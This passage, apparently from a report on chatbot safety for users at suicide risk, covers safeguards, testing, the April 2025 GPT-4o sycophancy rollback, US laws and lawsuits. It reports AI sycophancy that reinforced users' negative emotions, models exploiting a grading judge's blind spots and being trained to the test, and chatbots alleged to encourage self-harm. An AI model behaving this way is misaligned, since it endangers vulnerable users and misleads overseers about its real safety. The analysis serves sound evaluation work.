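Other companies that build apps on Claude write their own system prompts, so their users get the trained model but not the instructions Anthropic added for Claude.ai. The 58% score is the better warning for these companies, although their apps could do better or worse depending on their prompts. Telling Claude to act as a devoted companion, for example, could make it more reluctant to send people to anyone else.

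Anthropic encourages these developers to add comparable safeguards. They can copy the relevant parts of Anthropic's instructions from its *System Prompts* page, but they would still need to test the result, because the copied text might conflict with their other instructions.

Without a prompt, a model can also rely on outdated facts. Anthropic warns that Claude may then refer people to an eating disorder helpline that has closed, whereas instructions in the Claude.ai prompt have it refer them to one that is open. Updating a prompt is much quicker than retraining a model when a phone number changes, but every developer who uses the model has to make the same update.

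Even on Claude.ai, attention decay might weaken the prompt's effect in very long conversations.

### Notes that carry over to later conversations

A system prompt is the same for everyone, so it can't include the fact that a particular user talked about wanting to die last week. If that user opens a new conversation and makes an ordinary-looking request, the conversation may contain no sign that the model should be careful. OpenAI tried to fix this in May 2026 with what it calls safety summaries.

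A safety summary is a short, factual note about something in an earlier conversation that could matter in a dangerous situation. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes it. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The company says they aren't meant as a general memory of the user. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation to consider, and how long the note should influence replies.

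OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of earlier warning signs, and tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement in safe responses | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the scores behind these percentages, so it's unclear how often ChatGPT still failed after the change. If it responded safely in 40% of the multi-conversation tests before, a 39% improvement would bring it to 56%, and it would still fail in 44%. If it started at 70%, it would reach 97% and fail in 3%.

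The results also don't show how much the summaries contributed, because OpenAI changed the training as well. In a single conversation, the model can already read the earlier messages, so training probably produced most of the 50% improvement. Across several conversations, the summaries supply information the model would otherwise lack, but the model still has to use it well. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could test the old and new versions of the model, each with and without the summaries.

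In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most notes had minor flaws, or that most were perfect and a few were badly wrong. At the extreme, if every note scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have scored 1.

A wrong note could affect more than one reply. If the summarising model misclassified a novelist's plot as a personal confession, ChatGPT might respond too cautiously to the novelist's later requests until the note expired. Deleting notes after a limited time reduces this risk, but ChatGPT may then lose a warning about someone whose crisis returns months later.

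OpenAI checked whether the notes made everyday conversations worse, and found that replies were broadly comparable with and without them and that users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but an average over everyday chats can easily hide a problem for the few people whose notes are wrong. A better check for these people would use conversations with novelists, researchers and bereaved people whose earlier messages could be misread.

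### Banners and changes of model

One clear advantage of a helpline banner over a prompt is that it appears whatever the model writes. But it can't help people whose danger the classifier misses, and the audit of Ash, the mental health chatbot, suggests that there may be many of them. Ash's classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, which would be 40% of the conversations with real risk if there were about 200 such conversations, and 19% if there were 430.

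Two safeguards work well together when they miss different people. If a classifier detects mainly explicit statements, and the model becomes careful only after one, both will miss a user who only hints. Ash itself caught nearly all the cases its classifier missed, so the second layer added protection.

A banner also doesn't change the conversation. Someone might see a phone number above a reply that agrees with their hopelessness, and earlier studies of crisis referrals suggest that many people won't call.

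A classifier can instead send the conversation to a different model, which is called routing. OpenAI does this with sensitive conversations, but its estimate of the improvement in real use doesn't separate the effects of routing and its other changes. Fable 5 has a similar mechanism for other subjects. When its classifiers detect a dangerous request about cybersecurity, for example, Opus 4.8 takes over.

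Routing a conversation to a second model helps only if that model handles the subject better. In June, Fable 5 scored 96% on self-harm with the prompt and Opus 4.8 scored 85%, which suggests that moving a Claude.ai user from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have made a good response less likely. A developer therefore needs separate scores for each subject before deciding where to send a conversation.

The second model also has to continue a conversation that another model may have handled badly. Prefilled tests put a model in this position. Claude models have scored very differently on them, so a developer could use them to choose the second model.

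### Alerts and age limits

Alerting another person, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature does, is a stronger intervention than anything the chatbot can write. It can help a user who would ignore a helpline number, and the person alerted may already know the user well.

But the feature protects only people who have named someone to alert. If 5% of users did so, and people in danger were as likely to do it as anyone else, it could reach at most 60,000 of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate, even with perfect detection. People in danger may be less likely to sign up, because many turn to a chatbot to avoid the consequences of telling someone. Some might also stop confiding in it if they knew it could alert a relative. OpenAI's May results don't measure whether the alerts lead to help.

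Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude.ai, and requires companies that offer Claude to minors to add further safeguards. An adults-only limit, if their chatbots had enforced one, might have helped Sewell Setzer, who was 14, or Adam Raine, who was 16, but it would not have helped Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29.

Enforcing a limit requires knowing users' ages, and a developer who infers them from conversations is likely to make mistakes. Suppose 5% of users are under 18, and a system correctly identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 10% of adults for minors. Among 1,000 users, it would restrict 45 minors and 95 adults, and miss five minors. Asking those adults to prove their age would be a nuisance, but refusing to talk to them about suicidal thoughts could be dangerous.

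A strict limit could also lead teenagers to switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Researchers would need to know what teenagers use instead to find out whether the limit protects them, and the developer of the first chatbot usually can't see that.

### Safeguards inside the model

Some safeguards act on a model's internal activations as it runs, without retraining it or adding instructions. When Lu and colleagues kept two models' activations within the range of their usual assistant behaviour, both models gave safer replies in replayed conversations with vulnerable users. This method could be useful in long conversations because it wouldn't depend on the model still following a prompt from thousands of words earlier.

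A developer would have to check that the limits don't make a model worse at harmless role play, because playing a character also moves it away from its usual behaviour.

This method requires access to a model's internals, so a company that uses Claude or GPT through an API would have to rely on Anthropic or OpenAI to apply it. Anthropic already uses probes, which are small detectors trained on a particular model's internal activity, in its safeguards against cyberattacks. A similar probe for self-harm might detect danger that a user never states openly, but the developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should do next.

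## How do testing and training depend on each other?

A test doesn't change how a chatbot behaves, so it prevents harm only if it detects a failure, the developer acts on the result, and the remedy works. The remedy might be more training, a new instruction in the system prompt, or a decision not to release the model.

### The chain in numbers

The figures in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a chatbot would otherwise give 1,000 bad replies to people at risk. Tests detect the faults behind 80% of them, or 800 replies. The developer acts on the faults behind 70% of those, or 560. The remedy prevents 65% of those, or 364. The total therefore falls by

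0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.364, or about 36%.

The 65% matches OpenAI's estimate of how much its October 2025 changes reduced unsatisfactory replies about self-harm in real use. The other two percentages are guesses.

Of the 636 bad replies that remain, 200 come from faults the tests missed, 240 from faults the developer knew about and left alone, and 196 from faults the remedy didn't fully correct.

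| Change to the example | Reduction in bad replies |
|---|---|
| No change | 36.4% |
| Detection rises from 80% to 90% | 41.0% |
| Action rises from 70% to 80% | 41.6% |
| Remedy rises from 65% to 75% | 42.0% |
| Detection becomes perfect | 45.5% |
| Action becomes perfect | 52.0% |
| Remedy becomes perfect | 56.0% |
| All three reach 90% | 72.9% |
| The developer never acts | 0% |

Raising the lowest of the three rates by ten points helps most, though the differences here are small. Making the tests perfect and changing nothing else would still leave more than half of the bad replies. The total reduction can't exceed the lowest rate, so a developer that acts on only 30% of what it finds can't prevent more than 30% of the failures, however good its tests and training are.

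These averages can hide which failures remain. Suppose half of the bad replies are blatant, such as encouraging suicide, and half are subtle, such as missing a hint. Detection, action and remedy succeed 100%, 90% and 80% of the time for blatant failures, and 60%, 50% and 50% of the time for subtle ones. The averages are still 80%, 70% and 65%, but total failures now fall by about 44%. Blatant failures fall by 72% and subtle ones by only 15%. Tests of recent models show a similar pattern. Encouragement is now rare, but many models still fail to ask whether someone is safe.

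Training can also create new failures. If the training in the first example prevented 364 bad replies but made the model turn away 50 people who needed support, the net reduction in failures would be 31%.

Without testing a model before and after training, a developer can't tell whether the training removed 65% of the failures, removed none, or added some. It could add some, since training models to sound warmer made them more likely to agree with false beliefs. A developer who skips the initial test and trains the model on whatever seems sensible might still succeed, and might even correct faults that nobody had thought to test for. The effects of Anthropic's training on documents about Claude's principles carried over to unfamiliar situations, but the researchers know this only because they tested it.

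### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong. Adam Raine had died about two weeks before the release, so this update played no part in his death.

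OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model's training separately and then combines them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

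A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the flattering reply's lead is

0.4w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.6w − 0.2.

Training favours the flattering reply once approval's share, w, exceeds one third. Two changes that each gave approval a 20% share would be safe separately, but together they would raise it to 40%. A developer that tested each change only separately would miss the problem.

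OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users, but also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". A small group of ChatGPT users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

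None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new training had also rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well. The test would also have included few people in danger. If 100,000 people had taken part and 0.15% had shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as in OpenAI's later estimate, that would have been 150 people. Even if all 150 had received terrible replies, the average would hardly have changed.

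Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while others were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether these impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good numerical results. It released the update, mainly because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

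OpenAI failed to act on a warning, but detection had also partly failed, because the testers noticed a problem without identifying it. A company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. OpenAI could still have delayed the update, asked the testers what felt wrong, and written a short test for it.

OpenAI's remedy worked better. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, monitored how people used the model over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that it wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was quick because OpenAI already had a version to return to. If every earlier version had had the same fault, the company would have had to train it out or withdraw the product.

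OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release, even when other results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testers' judgement, and consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept these commitments.

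### How tests become training material

To write a good test, a developer has to define good and bad replies, and those definitions can also guide training. OpenAI uses its taxonomies, the guides it wrote with clinicians, for both testing and training.

Failed test conversations can become training examples. If a model doesn't ask whether a user is safe, a clinician can write the reply it should have given, and the developer can train the model on that reply. Fixing a fault this way takes many varied examples, because a model trained on one corrected conversation may learn only to handle that conversation.

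The model that grades a chatbot's replies in a test can also score them during reinforcement learning. This is much cheaper than asking clinicians to rate every reply, but it can make the test less useful, because training rewards the bad replies that the grading model wrongly passes.

Suppose 80% of a model's replies are good, and the judge passes all of these and fails four-fifths of the bad ones. Suppose also that we model training with Shapira and colleagues' idealised formula for reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, and a training strength of β = 2.

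| Replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 92.9% |
| Bad, and the judge catches them | 16% | 2.5% |
| Bad, and the judge passes them | 4% | 4.6% |
| Score according to the judge | 84% | 97.5% |

Training has reduced bad replies from 20% to about 7%. But the share the judge flags has fallen from 16% to 2.5%, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. The judge hasn't changed, but it now catches only 35% of bad replies, down from 80%, because those that remain are mostly the kind it can't detect.

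Stronger training would make this worse, because the score would approach 100% while nearly 5% of replies would still be bad. A developer can guard against this by testing the trained chatbot with a different judge and having clinicians read a sample of the replies that passed. The second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so using two models that both overrate warm replies would add little.

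### Training to the test

A model can improve its score without treating people any better. If a test awards a point for mentioning a crisis line, a developer can earn that point by training the model to add a phone number to every reply, even when the person has already explained why they won't call.

This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Barmina and colleagues' training would have scored as a nearly complete success on a test that counted only refusals and referrals, even though it made the model's replies less suited to people's situations.

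The most direct way to train to the test is to train on its questions, which can happen by accident when they appear in text a developer collects from the internet. A developer can also tune a model to the test's style, for example by training it on conversations with the same simulated users that the test uses. The model may then learn how those users reveal that they are in danger and do worse with real people, who reveal it differently.

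Vowels and colleagues point out that the materials needed to run VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL are public. This lets other researchers check and repeat the tests, but also lets developers train models on the scenarios and scoring rules. That possibility is a reason to be cautious about high scores on open tests, but it doesn't show that any developer has trained models this way.

One remedy is to withhold the test. K-Bench withholds its vignettes and scoring examples but publishes its general method, each model's settings and the overall results. Outsiders therefore can't check the cases for mistakes, and a developer with a low score can't read the conversations in which its model failed, which makes the problem harder to fix. The test also isn't completely secret, because testing a model through its developer's programming interface sends the simulated user's messages to that developer.

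Another remedy is to keep writing new cases. K-Bench varies 122 features of a person's situation, including grief, past risk, sources of protection and how openly the person talks. These features can be combined into many new cases, although K-Bench currently gives every model the same 200 vignettes to keep the comparison fair.

Testers can also use new cases to check whether a developer has trained a model too narrowly on the old ones. Suppose a model passes 95% of 200 published conversations but only 80% of 200 new ones written to the same specification. If the conversations are independent, the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about six points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new cases might be harder. To check, the tester could give both sets to a model that predates the published test. If that model scores about the same on both, the newer model has probably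 become too closely fitted to the published cases.

Changing the test cases makes it harder to follow progress over time, as Anthropic's shifting scores for Claude Mythos Preview suggest. A developer can avoid this by running the old and new models on both versions of the test whenever it changes.

Outside evaluators have less reason to want a high score, and they may look for faults that the developer's own staff haven't considered. But they often depend on the developer for access, as Transluce did for its information about real chats. Axios reports that Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, which will make it easier for others to check its work and for developers to train chatbots to pass its tests.

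The three companies responded to Transluce's findings in statements to Axios. OpenAI said the report showed encouraging progress and that it had more work under way. Anthropic said such reports helped show where its safeguards worked and where they could improve. Google said Gemini continued to improve. In these statements, no company committed to fixing a particular fault by a particular date. Transluce can publish its findings but can't make developers act on them.

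### What obliges a developer to act?

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves how to respond to a bad test result. Anthropic, for example, revised the Claude.ai system prompt after finding faults in Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. The first American laws on chatbots and suicide focus on what happens during a conversation and require little testing before release.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. The definition in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) includes any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and must publish details of it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses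 or $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, the operator's classifier may have improved, more users may have been in danger, or the company may have grown. The figure also leaves out users in danger whom the chatbot missed. A California legislative analysis records that lawmakers had replaced independent audits in the bill with this kind of self-reporting.

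New York's law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law doesn't define "reasonable" beyond the referrals. A company could therefore argue that its classifier is a reasonable effort even if it misses many users, and nobody would know how many it misses without a test.

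California went further on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties begin that July.

| | SB 243, California | New York's law | Adam's Law, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it mainly protects | All users | All users | Users under 18 |
| Testing before release | No duty | No duty | Risk assessment, including a summary of test results |
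| Acting on the results | No specific duty | No specific duty | Reasonable measures against each risk found |
| Checking that the remedy works | No duty | No duty | Independent audits for larger companies |
| Who can take an operator to court | People injured by a violation | State attorney general | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents for some violations |

Adam's Law is the only one of the three to cover every step of the chain. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot that children may use, the operator must assess the risks to them and describe how it tested for harm. It must then take reasonable measures against any risk it finds. An auditor's report must later include the operator's evidence that those measures worked. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text, which also requires an operator that relied only on public tests to justify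 that choice. This should discourage companies from training a chatbot merely to pass a published test.

The law sets no pass mark, however, and doesn't say how many conversations a test must include. An operator could run 50 conversations, find nothing wrong and have no risk to address, even though the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The law could also discourage operators from looking very hard, because it requires them to act on the risks they find. Auditors may notice if an operator isn't looking hard enough, but existing chatbots don't need a first audit until January 2029, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

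It is also unclear which updates would trigger a new assessment. The law covers those that materially change how a chatbot functions or performs. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so a company in the same position might decide it didn't need an assessment. The update would have been relevant to another part of the law, which requires reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery of children.

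An operator that keeps children off its chatbot avoids nearly all of these duties. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that such an operator would only have to check users' ages and publicly describe how it does so. The law would then do nothing to improve testing for a 29-year-old like Sophie Rottenberg.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost the operator up to $50 million. Harmed children and their parents can sue over failures in areas such as crisis support, default settings and harmful replies. They can't sue under this law merely because the operator neglected the risk assessment. Evidence about testing could still help their case, because a court would have to decide whether the operator had taken reasonable measures to prevent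 harmful replies.

In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Adam Raine's parents called SB 243 a serious and much-needed step. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version as too prescriptive and burdensome, according to a July analysis for the California State Assembly. Another group, the American Innovators Network, argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. OpenAI praised the bill's signing in October 2025, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. But *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

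Other states may add their own requirements. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy institute, warns that differing state rules could complicate compliance without protecting children well, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Differing rules are a smaller problem for testing than for product design, because a developer can run one thorough test and report the results to several states. Adam's Law allows this by accepting an assessment made for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar.

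Congress had not settled on a federal approach by late summer. The House passed a package of online safety measures for children in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate made its future unclear. In July, two senators proposed a bill to prohibit chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some of them covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

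### What the lawsuits claim

Lawsuits can pressure developers even where no law requires a test. Plaintiffs in several suits against OpenAI blame the design of ChatGPT and its safeguards, not just a particular reply. In July 2026, a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that a lack of safeguards led ChatGPT to deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

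In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence (failing to take reasonable care), including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight states also sued OpenAI that month, and many of their claims were similar to claims that states had recently settled with Meta. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states coordinated their cases, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages. Their complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations.

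Someone who blames a death on careless or hurried testing must show that a proper test would have found the fault, that a reasonable company would have acted on it, and that the remedy would have prevented this particular harm. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. At the rates in the earlier illustration, testing would have had only a 36% chance of preventing any one bad reply. But a court would look at the evidence in the individual case, and internal documents showing that the company had found the fault and ignored it would make the claim much stronger.

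The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's systems had already detected the danger to their son Adam, so their case depends less on what a better test might have found. If they can prove this allegation, the dispute will be about what OpenAI should have done and whether it would have helped. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

OpenAI has made a different argument in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company could make the same argument about a user's suicide, but it would be less convincing if the company's own classifier had flagged the conversation.

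A company that tests and monitors its chatbot thoroughly may collect evidence that plaintiffs can later use against it. If it looked less closely, it could more easily say it didn't know about a problem. Courts could reduce this incentive to test less by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself.
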